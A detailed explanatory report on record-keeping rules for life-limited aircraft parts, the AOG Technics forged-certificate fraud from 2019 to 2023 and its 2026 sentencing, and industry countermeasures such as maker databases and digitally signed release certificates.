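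US operators must record the "current status" of each life-limited part, which the FAA interprets as the total time on the part. In 1992, the agency's Chief Counsel told Senator Heflin that an operator's records must show "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the elapsed time is correct. The operator must be able to explain how it arrived at the figure. It needs an audit trail to the part's origin only if its records are too incomplete to determine the time accurately, and the FAA expected this to be the exception.

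Some FAA inspectors evidently understood the rule differently. In 2009, a lawyer for Phoenix Heliparts complained that the FAA's Scottsdale office was demanding back-to-birth records. In the FAA's *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009), the Chief Counsel's office agreed that the regulations do not require them and repeated the 1992 interpretation. The Scottsdale office said it asked for such records only when nothing else could establish a part's status. The FAA did not say whether Phoenix's records were good enough. It also wrote in one passage that records must show a part's status with a "high" degree of certainty and in others with a "sufficient" degree, so how much proof an operator needs is still debatable.

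The missing log puts the disk close to the exceptional case. If B's 2,400 cycles can't be confirmed, the FAA might want an audit trail, which the seller doesn't have. The agency said in 2002 that a part is unairworthy if its status cannot be established. It didn't say in 2009 whether an upper estimate, such as the 11,220 cycles here, would establish that status. An airline that wanted to rely on the estimate would be wise to ask its FAA office whether it is acceptable before buying the disk.

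EU law comes closer to the market's custom, although EASA says its rules don't use the term "back-to-birth". An operator must keep an in-service history record for each life-limited part, showing when the part entered and left service and how much life it had accumulated. But under the British guidance, the operator doesn't have to keep a release certificate and detailed maintenance records for every installation and removal in that history. More is required when the life limit depends on the engine. IATA says the operator then needs a full set of prior installation records, and a back-to-birth record is one way to provide it. EASA has listed conflicting interpretations of the need for back-to-birth traceability as a problem for its rulemaking to address.

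### When the disk comes out of an engine

US law is most specific about the removal of life-limited parts. Before 2002, the record-keeping rules stopped applying once a part was taken off the aircraft. Shops recorded the status of parts they meant to reuse, but they retired most parts slightly before the limit because too few cycles remained to justify refitting them. They often sold these retired parts for scrap without recording their status. The FAA had seen scrapped parts return to aircraft, and it had found parts beyond their limits during accident investigations and routine checks.

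Congress ordered the agency to act, and the agency issued section 43.10. Since April 15, 2002, anyone who removes a life-limited part from an aircraft, engine or propeller has had to control it in a way that deters its use beyond the limit. The rule also covers salvage companies without an FAA certificate. It exempts a shop that takes a disk out for maintenance and puts it back in the same engine, provided the engine hasn't run in the meantime.

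The eCFR lists six specific methods and allows others that the FAA approves or accepts:

| Method | What the remover does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Keeps the part number, serial number and life status on paper or computer | Nothing physically ties the record to the part |
| Tag | Attaches the same details to the part | Somebody can lose or remove the tag |
| Non-permanent mark | Writes the life status on the part | The mark can come off |
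| Permanent mark | Marks the life status lastingly, under the design holder's instructions | Marking can weaken some parts |
| Segregation | Keeps a record and stores the part away from usable ones | Someone may later move the part without its record |
| Mutilation | Damages the part beyond repair, so that nobody can make it look airworthy | The owner may not agree to it |

Whoever removes the part can choose any of these methods, and tagging is the most common, according to AviationPros' *Life-Limited Parts*. Segregation can suit expired parts of a new design, because the FAA may raise their limit once it has more experience with the design. A shop may therefore store expired blades in a separate bin instead of destroying them.

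Some commenters wanted the FAA to make shops mutilate every expired part. The agency answered that it had no authority to make people destroy their own property. But it recommended mutilating or permanently marking parts before selling them for scrap, because a scrap dealer could remove a tag.

The FAA noted that the record a remover must pass on with a part need only contain the part's current status. A tag for the example disk could therefore comply by listing only the part number, serial number 8053 and 6,300 cycles. It wouldn't show that 2,400 of those cycles came from B's unsupported figure.

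As worded, the rule requires only the person who removed the part to pass on the record. If C's repair shop takes out the disk and sells it to a broker, the shop has to hand over the tag. The broker didn't remove the disk, so section 43.10 doesn't require the broker to give the tag to the next buyer. In practice, the broker will want to, because no installer can lawfully use the disk without evidence of its status.

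### Why buyers want more

The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Confirming Current Life Status* (2005) told accredited distributors that they needed only records of a part's current status and said some customers want back-to-birth traceability. But most customers want it, and the lawyer writing in Aviation Maintenance Magazine challenges readers to try selling a life-limited part without it.

The best argument for the custom is that it lets a buyer check the total. Suppose a dishonest broker changes 6,300 to 2,300 on the last status sheet. A buyer who sees only that sheet has no reason to object. But a buyer who also has A's status sheet and C's log can add 2,100 and 1,800 to get 3,900, so 2,300 must be wrong, even though B's log is missing. To deceive a buyer who has the full record, the broker would have to change several papers from different companies and make them all agree.

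The Aviation Suppliers Association argued in 2019 that asking for more such paperwork is a poor defense against counterfeiters because false papers are easier to make than false parts. It considers the maker's packaging slightly more reliable because packaging is harder to copy and trademark law punishes people who try. It also points out that US agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to impose record-keeping requirements, and that no agency has ever obtained that approval for back-to-birth records.

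This argument is strong for a new bolt, where the buyer mainly needs to know who made it. The association was responding in particular to customers who had begun to demand full histories for such parts. The argument is weaker for a used disk, because the maker's packaging can't show how often the disk has flown. The association is right that a determined forger could invent the entire folder and make the numbers agree. To catch that, the buyer would have to ask A, C and the repair shops whether they issued the papers. The association also represents companies that would sell parts more easily if buyers asked for fewer documents.

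Airlines and leasing companies have further reasons to want a complete record. Replacing a disk means taking the engine apart, so an airline wants one that will last until the next planned shop visit. The example disk might have 13,700 cycles left or 120, depending on what B did with it. If the airline leases its engines, the owner may reject the disk when the lease ends and make the airline pay to replace it. Even a buyer who trusts the cautious figure of 8,780 must expect that the next buyer won't. If enough buyers think this way, the disk is worth little more than its metal, although a regulator might let it fly for thousands more cycles.

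In *LLP Traceability Implementation* (2020), a presentation on its new guidance, the airlines' association IATA wrote of the market that "the value is in the 'paperwork'". It also criticized how far buyers' demands for documents have gone. IATA says the early demands responded to real errors in counting and parts of doubtful origin, but many later ones have no obvious justification. Once some buyers ask for a new document, others follow because they fear their parts will be harder to resell without it. Sellers often can't obtain the document years later, so usable parts become harder to sell.

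The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Committee Updates for Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts* (2025) describes a committee's work to revise the guidance to limit such demands. Under the committee's draft, buyers should not ask for a voluntary statement from before that type of statement existed. The clearance statement dates from 2014, for example, and statements about storage became common only during the COVID-19 pandemic. IATA accepted the draft with minor changes in March 2025 and asked the committee to also cover landing gear and auxiliary power units. SAE International's *Component Traceability Requirements for Life-Limited Parts* (2024) had already offered a common definition of back-to-birth traceability for landing gear.

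Bhate, Jain and colleagues (2026) hope to recover parts whose papers are scattered. *Enabling Circularity in the Aerospace Maintenance Ecosystem through Generative-AI Driven Back-to-Birth Traceability* proposes using language models, combined with software that calculates the life used, to produce records ready for an audit. This could help if B's log were unsorted in a leasing company's archive. If the log no longer exists, the software can at best organize the surviving papers, and the buyer would need to check that the language model hadn't invented flights to fill the gap.

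## The AOG Technics fraud, 2019 to 2026

Buyers of new bolts usually ask for a certificate showing that an approved company made them, not a back-to-birth record. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the London broker AOG Technics sold tens of thousands of small engine parts with forged certificates. Most were for the CFM56, which powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture of the French company Safran and the American company GE Aerospace, makes the engine. The most detailed public account of the fraud is *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026), by the judge who sentenced AOG's director.

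### A broker that looked larger than it was

Jose Zamora Yrala had worked in aviation since 2011. He incorporated AOG Technics on February 17, 2015, as its only director and shareholder. By that August he was also a sales manager at GA Telesis UK, an aviation services company. AOG did little business until 2019. Over the next four and a half years it sent 67 customers 276 invoices for 65,014 parts, worth about £7.72 million.

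*The Great Airplane Engine Scam* (Berberi, 2026), an investigation for the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, puts AOG's profit at about €25,000 for 2019, €2.5 million for the twelve months to February 2020 and €2.7 million for the year to February 2023. If these figures are right, AOG's profit in the two later years came to more than half of everything it invoiced in the whole period, so it can't have paid much for its stock. According to Picken, this was possible because a part without a certificate from its maker is harder to sell and worth less, and AOG supplied the missing certificate itself.

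The only other people on AOG's payroll were Zamora's then wife, her brother and the family's nanny. But customers received emails and documents from people including a sales manager called Michael Klein, an accounts manager called Martina Spencer and a quality director called David Stevens. Picken concluded that Zamora had invented them to make the company seem more substantial. Berberi adds that dozens of supposed employees had LinkedIn profiles with stock photographs, and that AOG claimed on its website to have warehouses in Britain, Frankfurt, Miami and Singapore. The invented quality staff may have been especially useful, since customers would expect a parts supplier to have someone other than the salesman responsible for checking the parts.

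AOG also had a real credential. Transonic Aviation, which audited distributors under the FAA's voluntary accreditation program, listed AOG as a client on an archived page from June 4, 2023, which Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson found for an October 2023 Reuters report. AOG's certificate was due to expire on July 5. The reporters didn't say when Transonic first accredited AOG or what its auditors examined, and Transonic didn't respond to them. The Aviation Suppliers Association said it had never certified AOG.

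The US Department of Transportation's inspector general had repeatedly warned that this voluntary system needed closer oversight. In 2024, the year after the AOG notices, the FAA stopped accepting TAC 2000, Transonic's own standard. The timing alone doesn't show that AOG was the reason.

### How Zamora made the papers

Zamora began by editing real certificates. Between January 2019 and March 2020, a logistics technician in TAP Air Portugal's maintenance division sent him copies of about 140 apparently genuine ones from a personal email account, under the subject line "certs". Zamora changed some of the details and sent the altered certificates to AOG's customers with parts of unverified origin.

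In April 2020 Zamora started making certificates of his own. A Spanish graphic designer emailed him editable PDFs of a Safran certificate and of the makers' shipping memos, with two font files he needed to install to open them. With an editable form, he no longer had to find a genuine certificate close to the one he needed. From December 2020 to March 2022 he also discussed forging documents with another associate over Skype. His phone's search history included a question about whether edits to a PDF can be hidden.

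Investigators found 197 false certificates on his devices. He had made them in the formats used by the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and China, and Picken called them "almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates".

A buyer shown a Safran certificate by a small London broker would naturally ask how the broker got the part. Zamora answered this with forged trace documents, the commercial papers that show where a seller obtained its goods. They included 93 Memos of Shipment that appeared to record AOG's purchases directly from Safran, and at least 41 part or material certification forms. Because Zamora controlled the certificate, the shipping memo and the seller's form, he could make the part numbers, quantities and dates match, and a receiving inspector who compared them might find no contradiction.

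Some of the false entries were signatures. Hepher and colleagues describe a low-pressure turbine blade that was sold to a Florida firm in 2019 and had been approved by a "Geoffrey Chirac". CFM said that the people behind these approvals didn't exist. Zamora was still altering TAP's certificates at the time of the sale, so he was apparently already using invented inspectors. No buyer is known to have questioned the name for four years.

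By Picken's count, 211 of AOG's 276 invoices covered parts with false certificates. Those invoices covered 60,234 parts sold to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, about 90% of AOG's revenue. The Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecuted the case, gives the same sales figure in *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* and says Zamora worked from his home office.

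Most of the false certificates showed parts as new, but in at least one sale, in March 2023, AOG invoiced TAP for 14 parts as overhauled, with certificates supposedly from Pratt & Whitney. It is less clear what AOG's parts really were. Picken reasons that AOG must have bought them either without certificates or with certificates that Zamora felt unable to use. That would fit genuine parts from old engines whose papers had disappeared, unused surplus stock without papers, or parts from a maker not approved to produce them. CFM suspected the first and feared that forged papers were helping sellers pass off old parts as new.

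### Why small parts suited him

AOG's stock was mostly nuts, bolts, bushings, seals, washers, dampers and blades. On average, a part with a false certificate sold for about £115. The 34,372 parts that TAP bought with forged Safran and GE certificates averaged about £35 each. At that price, no buyer is likely to cut a part open for laboratory testing or spend an hour checking it by phone.

Small parts are useful to a forger because they are cheap and because the rules don't require a serial number on the authorized release certificate for most of them. If Zamora had sold two fuel pumps on copies of one certificate, both pumps would have needed the same serial number, and the shop that supposedly released them could have found that it had handled only one. Washers have no serial numbers, so he could reuse a certificate whenever he sold the same type of part, and Picken says he sometimes did.

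Customers who compared their papers might not have noticed anything wrong either. The FAA allows brokers to split a batch, so two airlines can properly hold copies of the same certificate. Only Safran could have confirmed that the batch on an AOG certificate had never existed.

Forgery took little work per part because AOG Technics sold parts in large batches. Invoices with false papers covered about 285 parts on average, and one certificate could cover hundreds of identical parts, as Aviation Week's *FAA Notice Adds Details To AOG Technics Parts-Sale Scheme* pointed out in September 2023. Zamora could edit one form and ship a box of washers, while a dealer who sold turbine disks with invented histories would have to forge several companies' records for every disk.

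Picken doesn't mention the packaging AOG's parts arrived in, so it is hard to judge whether a closer look at the bags would have helped.

### What raised the alarm

TAP's maintenance division, which overhauls engines for other airlines as well as its own, first bought parts from AOG in April 2022. By June 2023 it had received 51 invoices, and 50 of them involved forged certificates that had passed TAP's checks. The parts went into 52 engines.

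Reports disagree about how the fraud was discovered. According to Picken, TAP and CFM had been trying since February 27, 2023, to settle the correct configuration of some dampers, which reduce vibration, for the second stage of the low-pressure turbine. These dampers had come from the engine maker itself. Around June 21, TAP mentioned that it had also received the same type of damper from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate. TAP sent the details, and CFM and Safran replied that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate wasn't an employee.

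Hepher and colleagues report that CFM gave the same part, airline and date in its 2023 court filing, and added that the damper "appeared to be older than represented". Petersen (2023), in *Fake Boeing and Airbus Engine Parts Found*, and Berberi write that TAP's workers saw signs of wear on the supposedly factory-new part.

Other reports name a different part. Rayo's *Surrey man jailed for selling £7m of counterfeit aircraft parts*, citing the SFO, says TAP found a bolt from AOG that wouldn't fit an engine. A report carried by the International Federation of Airworthiness repeats this account. The SFO's written statement on the sentencing says only that an airline contacted Safran about "an AOG part".

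The evidence for the damper is much stronger. The judge's chronology and the manufacturer's filing both identify it, and neither the judge's remarks nor the filing as reported attributes the problem to a bolt. TAP did buy bolts from AOG, so one may have failed to fit on another occasion. The evidence that the damper was worn is good but not conclusive. CFM described the wear in a court document soon after the event, but Picken, who had the prosecution's full case, doesn't mention it. Both accounts could be true, because staff who had spent months examining one set of dampers would have been well placed to notice that another set looked used.

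Wear could expose this fraud because the papers described the dampers as new, and a mechanic can see the marks that running in an engine can leave on a part. If the certificate had described the dampers as overhauled, some wear might have seemed normal. Wear also may not show on every part, since a washer that has done little work may still look new.

After the damper came under suspicion, a question to Safran, the company named on the certificate, settled the matter. According to Berberi, Safran confirmed the problem within a few hours. Any customer could have asked the same question in 2019.

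### Zamora's replies, and the errors on the forms

TAP contacted Zamora on June 27, and he apologized for the "confusion". The next day "David Stevens" wrote that it was "imperative" for TAP to return the dampers so that his team could inspect them. Doing so would have given the suspect the best physical evidence. TAP instead kept the dampers in quarantine, as the procedure for suspected unapproved parts requires. On July 5, the day AOG's Transonic certificate was due to expire, CFM and Safran confirmed that the damper's release certificate and shipping memo were forgeries. According to CFM's filing, TAP had found 24 AOG forms with significant discrepancies within 20 days of the first query. Safran confirmed more forgeries on July 12, and TAP informed Britain's CAA the next day.

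Later that month, TAP also brought GE some bushings that AOG had sold it for another engine, the CF6. On September 21 the FAA issued a public notice about them, the FAA's *Unapproved Parts Notification* (2023), with a list of ways in which AOG's forms might differ from GE's:

| Place on Form 8130-3 | GE's form for a new part | AOG's forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Block 7, description | "BUSHING SHRD (IGV)" | "Bushing" |
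| User/installer responsibilities | Standard text | Text missing |
| Blocks 6 to 11, 13c and 13e | Ordinary type | Bold type |
| Blocks 14a to 14e | Grayed out | Not grayed out |

Blocks 14a to 14e are only for repaired parts, so an inspector who knew the form well might have noticed that they weren't grayed out, or that text was missing. The shortened description and the bold type would have looked wrong only to someone with a genuine GE form for comparison. Some of AOG's customers presumably had one, since they also bought from GE.

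Other mistakes could be found only by checking the makers' own files. Petersen reports that the reference and purchase order numbers on the damper's papers didn't add up. An installer also couldn't tell from the papers whether Safran employed a Geoffrey Chirac. The next forger can read the FAA's notice and correct the typeface, but correcting the form won't put a matching order in Safran's records.

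Addison Schonland, an analyst at the consultancy AirInsight whom Berberi quotes, blames the buyers for putting savings before verification. He says routine checks against the FAA's and EASA's lists should have shown that AOG was new and unknown. But neither agency licenses brokers, and a buyer who looked in the spring of 2023 could have found AOG's accreditation from Transonic. The criticism is fairer if it means that buyers should have telephoned Safran. Picken was more sympathetic, saying buyers were entitled to assume that an approved inspector had verified the parts. Still, at least 50 companies bought parts with these papers, and the published accounts credit only TAP with asking the question that ended the fraud.

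### Finding 60,000 parts

On July 19, 2023, the CAA learned that AOG's parts affected 52 engines maintained by TAP and two aircraft on the British register. Operators grounded the aircraft until mechanics had replaced the parts. The next day the CAA asked AOG for an urgent meeting. Zamora answered that he was on holiday and would instruct lawyers. When the CAA sent him a list of suspect parts and asked who had supplied them, he said AOG could show the provenance of the rest of its stock back to the manufacturer and that he would collect the information.

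The CAA and EASA went public on August 4. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* said AOG had not yet explained where the parts or the false certificates came from. It asked airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for anything obtained from AOG, directly or indirectly, and to contact the organization named on each part's certificate. If that organization hadn't issued the certificate, EASA told them to quarantine the part, and recommended replacing it if it was already in an engine.

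Every company had to do this for itself. When a serialized component turns out to be defective, its maker can publish the serial numbers and mechanics can look for them on the parts. AOG's washers had no numbers that would distinguish them from Safran's. If a repair shop had bought washers from a distributor that had bought them from AOG, the invoice would show the distributor's name. The shop might have had nothing in its files naming AOG unless the distributor had passed on the forged shipping memo, which listed AOG as Safran's customer. If the shop did find the purchase, it would then have to search its work orders for engines that had received washers of that part number. If the storeroom had mixed AOG's washers with another supplier's, every engine on the list would be suspect.

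AOG held the list of its customers, which would have shortened the search. From August 18 to September 11 its lawyers gave the CAA information about the suppliers, certificates and buyers of the parts on the regulator's list. On September 18 the CAA sent a second list because it had identified more parts. The manufacturers had no list of all AOG's sales, so they sued to get one. On September 20 the High Court in London ordered AOG and Zamora to disclose, within 14 days, every sale of GE and CFM engine parts since 2015, according to *High Court orders disclosure of sales of GE and CFM jet engine*, published by Quadrant Chambers, the barristers' chambers that acted for the manufacturers. The order also covered AOG's purchases and the names and addresses of its real suppliers.

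The number of affected engines rose as the search continued. CFM knew of 68 when Fortune (2023) reported CFM's lawsuit on September 8. Two weeks later, Fortune (2023) reported that Safran's chief executive still couldn't say how large the problem was. Aviation Week then put the total at about 90. In October, after the makers had obtained AOG's records, CFM counted 126, expected more, and admitted that it had bought some of the parts. A Reuters report from October 24, copied onto the pilots' forum PPRuNe, put the total at 145 engines, more than half of them already out of service.

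In February 2026 Berberi put the number of affected engines at about 200, less than 1% of the 21,000 CFM56s in service. That share is small for passengers, but it didn't make tracing much easier. Nobody knew at the start which engines had the parts, so operators of the other 20,800 had to search their records too. The figure includes only engines in which someone found and reported AOG's parts.

### Airlines that never dealt with AOG

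American Airlines bought AOG parts only through other suppliers, and it relied on the false records that came with them. After learning of the problem, it grounded aircraft, searched its fleet and found unapproved parts from AOG in 28 engines.

American put its costs at $29.2 million, more than $1 million an engine. The largest item was $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines. Repair labor and materials came to $11.8 million, and the remaining $1.5 million was for engine removal, shipping and lost profits. Much of the expense came from taking engines out of use to reach the small parts, which can themselves have been only a minor share of the total.

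AOG's parts also reached airlines through repair shops. TAP fitted AOG's bolts to customers' engines, including easyJet's. Travel Radar reports that Ryanair found AOG parts, also obtained through third parties, in two aircraft. The airlines' own purchasing staff would not have dealt with AOG in either case, so they had no occasion to assess it as a supplier.

TAP lost €6.58 million, among the heaviest losses of the direct customers. About €2.6 million of that went on replacement parts and related materials and logistics. Another €3 million came from turning away profitable work in the summer of 2023 while TAP's engine shop dealt with the problem. Ethiopian Airlines lost $5.73 million and GE lost $3.8 million.

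The SFO calculates total losses of £39.3 million, nearly six times what AOG received for the parts with false certificates. The true total is probably higher, because the figure uses information from only some of the victims, covers 47,407 of the 65,014 parts AOG sold, and excludes the future business that companies lost because of the scandal. Zamora's barrister pointed out that the figure may include some double counting, for instance if American claimed both for leasing engines and for the profits it lost while aircraft stood idle. But American's entire claim for lost profits is $0.4 million, so removing it would barely change the total.

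### From the search to the sentence

The SFO opened its investigation on October 31, 2023, and worked with the Portuguese authorities. On December 6 officers searched Zamora's home in Surrey and arrested him. He answered "no comment" to their questions but in a written statement accepted responsibility for the falsified certificates. Two weeks later investigators searched goods in transit at a warehouse in Hayes, near Heathrow.

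The prosecution then took more than two years. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Zamora with fraudulent trading on May 28, 2025, according to its case page, *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024). He admitted the charge on December 1, 2025. It covers running a company for a fraudulent purpose and carries up to ten years in prison, according to Bloomberg's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025).

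Picken sentenced Zamora at Southwark Crown Court on February 23, 2026. Under the English guidelines for fraud, an offender with high culpability who causes losses of £500,000 or more normally faces between five and eight years. Zamora's culpability was high because he had led the fraud, planned it carefully, kept it going for four and a half years and deceived many customers. Picken chose seven years, near the top of the range, because the losses were far above £500,000 and the fraud had more or less completely undermined the rules that protect air passengers. He took off a third for the guilty plea, which left four years and eight months. Zamora will serve up to half of that in custody and is banned from acting as a company director for eight years.

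Picken called the fraud "reckless at best". Zamora told the court that it began as a shortcut to help a new business and that he then could not stop. Compensation and confiscation will be decided at later hearings. Burges Salmon's *SFO secures conviction of company director for fraudulent trading of aircraft parts*, a law firm's note from the week of the sentence, says the Portuguese investigation is still open.

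### Whether the parts were dangerous

Nobody has publicly linked a failure in flight to a part from AOG. *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (Broderick, 2026), in Aviation Week, reports that there were no such incidents in service. According to Bodell, CFM said in 2023 that none of the engines with these parts had been in an accident.

Zamora said in the written basis for his plea that he had believed all the parts were airworthy and that customers would carry out their own checks. Picken didn't accept that anyone could know the parts were airworthy, because without genuine documents nobody could establish whether they were new, whether they met the standards for a certificate, or whether inspections would have caught a defect. He didn't pursue the question further because the sentence depended on the fraud and the losses, not on the quality of the parts.

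The evidence about where the parts came from is mixed. When Hepher and colleagues wrote in October 2023, there were no reports of counterfeit parts, and the problem appeared to be the paperwork. But EASA had told Bloomberg that in each confirmed case the supposed manufacturer denied being the source of either the part or the certificate (Insurance Journal, 2023). In his statement that December, Zamora admitted that AOG "sometimes (but not always)" sold parts as the original manufacturers' when they weren't. So the stock probably included some parts that the engine makers had never produced, though no one has published how many, or who made them.

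The clean service record is real evidence that the parts were safe, since some may have flown for as long as four years. It is weaker evidence for parts that AOG sold in the last months, and it doesn't show how any of them would have held up over a normal working life, because airlines removed the parts once they found them. Bogus parts have caused harm before. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites an FAA review that connected unapproved parts to 174 accidents and minor incidents between 1973 and 1996, with 17 deaths. None involved a major airline, though a former head of quality control at Northwest Airlines thought the official records understated the problem.

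Examining the parts removed from the engines could show more. Safran asked TAP for the suspect dampers in July 2023 so it could investigate them, but neither Picken nor the SFO reports what Safran found.

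## Aviation's repairs: maker databases and signed certificates

Safran confirmed within a few hours that something was wrong with the damper's certificate, but no customer is known to have asked before TAP did. The Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition formed in February 2024 to study the case and the wider security of the parts trade. Its founders were Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran, the repair company StandardAero, and the airlines American, Delta and United. Its chairs are Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the US accident investigation board, and John Porcari, a former deputy transportation secretary.

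The Coalition assembled 38 experts from 24 organizations and published its report on October 9, 2024. The report made 13 recommendations for the engine supply chain, grouped under accrediting vendors, digitizing documents and signatures, and tracing parts, according to GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts from Entering Aviation* (2024).

The recommendations are voluntary, though the Coalition's members are large buyers and can write them into their contracts. But a contract binds only the direct supplier, and American got its AOG parts through other companies. The Aviation Suppliers Association, which represents many of the distributors in between, joined the Coalition only in 2025, after the recommendations were published.

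### What the Coalition recommended for documents and small parts

The Coalition wants the industry to move to digital release certificates. These need digital signatures as well as a digital format, since Zamora's forgeries were PDFs.

Another recommendation is a service for checking certificates. An installer would send details such as the tracking number, part number, quantity and date to the organization that supposedly issued the form, and learn whether they match its files. Few buyers would phone the maker about every box of cheap parts, but a computer could check each one for almost nothing. Safran's system would have found no match for the certificates Zamora invented.

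Such a service could not safely display the whole certificate to anyone who typed in a tracking number, because a forger could use it to collect genuine forms, which Zamora had to obtain from a technician at TAP. Answering only "match" or "no match" would reveal much less. But a match would show only that the issuer once produced a certificate with those entries, so an unaltered copy of a real certificate would match even if it came with a box of unrelated washers. The service would also cover only issuers that connect their files to it, which could leave out a small repair station that keeps its forms in a filing cabinet, or one that has closed.

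The Coalition also proposed a voluntary database of back-to-birth records. Each holder of a part with a serial number could add an entry when the part arrived or left. Bolts have no individual serial numbers, so a database could at most track their batch, and only until a storeroom mixed two batches in one bin. Because the database is voluntary, a missing entry could mean that the part is bogus or that an honest owner never joined. A buyer could treat a gap as a warning only if nearly everyone who handled that kind of part participated.

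Scrap control doesn't depend on documents. A forger who sells old parts as new needs a supply of old parts, and CFM suspected that AOG's stock included some. A shop that destroys worn-out dampers before they leave the building keeps them out of that supply. In January 2026, thieves diverted containers of engine parts on their way to be scrapped. If the parts had been mutilated first, they would have been worth only their metal. StandardAero has since used a Coalition webinar to show other companies, especially smaller suppliers, how to control unserviceable and scrap material.

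### GE's records of its parts and signatories

GE Aerospace now checks parts described as new against its existing records of the new material it has made. That check could have caught the bushings AOG sold to TAP for the CF6 engine even if their forms had contained none of the errors the FAA listed.

GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) describes a tool that checks a signatory's identity, employment and authority. GE will use it in its repair shops and at the facilities that support engines still on the wing. GE had already digitized important repair paperwork and used AI to check that the entries are valid and agree with other records.

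A signer can pass some of the three checks and fail others. "Geoffrey Chirac", named as the approver of a turbine blade for AOG, would fail the identity check because he didn't exist. A real person who never worked for Safran would fail on employment, and a real Safran accountant would pass on employment but fail on authority. The tool also needs records of who was authorized to sign on the certificate's date. An inspector may have signed a valid certificate in 2019 and retired in 2021, and a check against today's staff list would reject it. GE didn't explain in its announcement where the tool gets this information for people at other companies.

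Zamora could have passed all three checks by copying the name of a genuine inspector, presumably from one of the certificates that TAP's technician sent him. Confirming that an inspector exists and is authorized to sign doesn't show that the inspector signed this form. To confirm that, GE would need the issuer's copy of the form or a signature that only the inspector could have made.

The comparison with GE's production records has its own gaps:

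- It covers what GE made. Many CFM56 parts come from Safran, and GE's records can confirm those only if Safran shares its own.
- A worn GE part with a copy of a genuine GE certificate may match, because the part number and batch are real. For a washer without a serial number, GE would also have to notice that buyers had presented more washers than the batch contained.
- A repaired part may have a genuine GE origin and a forged repair certificate. GE knows that it built the part, but an independent shop's files are the place to find out whether that shop repaired it.

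GE's checks also help GE's own shops first. TAP runs its own engine shop, so to benefit it would have needed access to the same records or a supplier who had used them. Protecting engine makers is still worthwhile, since CFM itself had bought some of AOG's parts.

### A battery with a signed certificate

A signed certificate lets the receiver check a form without consulting the maker's production files. Boeing (2025) announced on October 13, 2025 that it had completed the industry's first parts shipment with a digital Form 8130-3. Its service center in Davie, Florida, had serviced the main battery of a 737 and sent it to Southwest Airlines in Dallas.

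The certificate traveled separately from the battery, as data on a platform run by Aeroxchange, a company that airlines and suppliers use to exchange purchase orders and similar messages. Aviation Week's *First Electronic 8130-3 Issued, Marking Digital Records Milestone* says the platform lets an issuer write the certificate, transmits it, and displays a replica in a familiar format such as a PDF. Aeroxchange's chief executive, Al Koszarek, told the magazine that sending the certificate is a natural companion to sending the purchase order. In principle, a computer could then compare the part numbers on the two documents before the part arrives.

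Boeing says the certificate relies on X.509, the usual standard for certificates that tie a public key to a name. An X.509 certificate identifies the signer, while the release certificate describes the battery. Microsoft's *X.509 Digital Certification* explains that the receiver can check an X.509 certificate with only the public key of the certificate authority that signed it.

A careful receiver of such a battery would make five checks:

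| Check | How the receiver makes it | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Tests the signature with the signer's public key | Somebody changed the record after signing, or used another key |
| Signer | Tests the certificate authority's signature on the X.509 certificate | Somebody may have made a key in the signer's name |
| Status | Consults a revocation list or an online service | The authority has withdrawn the signer's certificate |
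| Authority | Compares the signer and the shop with the approvals they hold | The signer is real but may not release batteries |
| Object | Compares the part and serial numbers with those on the battery | The record belongs to another battery |

Boeing says the digital certificate authenticates the signer's identity and ensures the document's integrity, which corresponds to the first two rows. Its claim that Southwest verified the battery's "authenticity and airworthiness" through the digital process goes a little far. Software can establish that Boeing's shop released this serial number, but Southwest still has to decide whether the battery is fit to install, and a mechanic has to look at it.

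Verifying the signer's identity depends on which certificate issuers the receiver accepts. Someone repeating Zamora's fraud could create a "Safran" key and sign its certificate himself. Adobe's *About digital signature technology* recommends such self-signed certificates only when the recipient is certain that the owner can be trusted, and a buyer dealing with an unknown broker has no such certainty. The fraud fails only if the customer's software requires a certificate from an authority that verifies its applicants. The airlines' standard for this is ATA Spec 42, which GlobalSpec describes as a framework for managing digital identities in air transport, with standard certificate profiles and policies for issuing and using certificates.

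Checking a signer's status leaves a shorter gap. Certificate authorities typically update their revocation lists periodically, so signatures made with a stolen key may still pass the check until the next list appears.

A signer's authority is harder to check because designees, manufacturers and repair stations use Form 8130-3 for different purposes. In June 2025, while the FAA was rewriting its instructions for the form, ARSA and the Aircraft Electronics Association sent it their own version, which separated these uses more clearly. They argued that only the type of certificate or authorization in the signature block distinguishes an airworthiness approval from an authorized release. Software that checks a signer's authority would have to read both the name and that entry correctly.

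Boeing calls the file "encrypted" and the record "immutable". Encryption hides a message from outsiders, but an installer needs the signature, which shows who wrote the record and whether anyone has changed it. The signature doesn't prevent changes; it makes them detectable. Boeing also claims a verifiable record "throughout its lifecycle", but the certificate covers one shop visit, and the battery's next repair will need another certificate.

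Like any signed record, the certificate would also pass if an authorized employee had signed for work that nobody did, or if somebody had moved the identification plate to a different battery. But AOG's forms came from people with no authority to issue them, so signed certificates would have been a strong defense against most of those forms if TAP had refused all others.

### Split batches and blockchain

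Boeing's battery was an easy case because it had a serial number and the shop that did the work sent it directly to the airline that would use it. AOG mostly sold new parts without serial numbers, which often pass through brokers between the maker and the installer.

Suppose Safran signs a digital certificate for 500 seals and a broker wants to sell 200 of them. If the broker writes the new quantity into the signed file, as the FAA allows on a paper copy, the signature no longer matches. If the broker prints the form and writes on it, there is no digital signature to check. The FAA also allows a separate statement that accompanies the copy and cites the original's tracking number. This works much better for a signed file because the broker can leave Safran's record unchanged and sign the statement with its own key.

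A dishonest broker could still sell more than 500 seals this way, since each airline would see only its own statement. The broker's signature on each statement would give the airlines good evidence against the broker afterwards, but nothing would have stopped the parts from reaching an engine.

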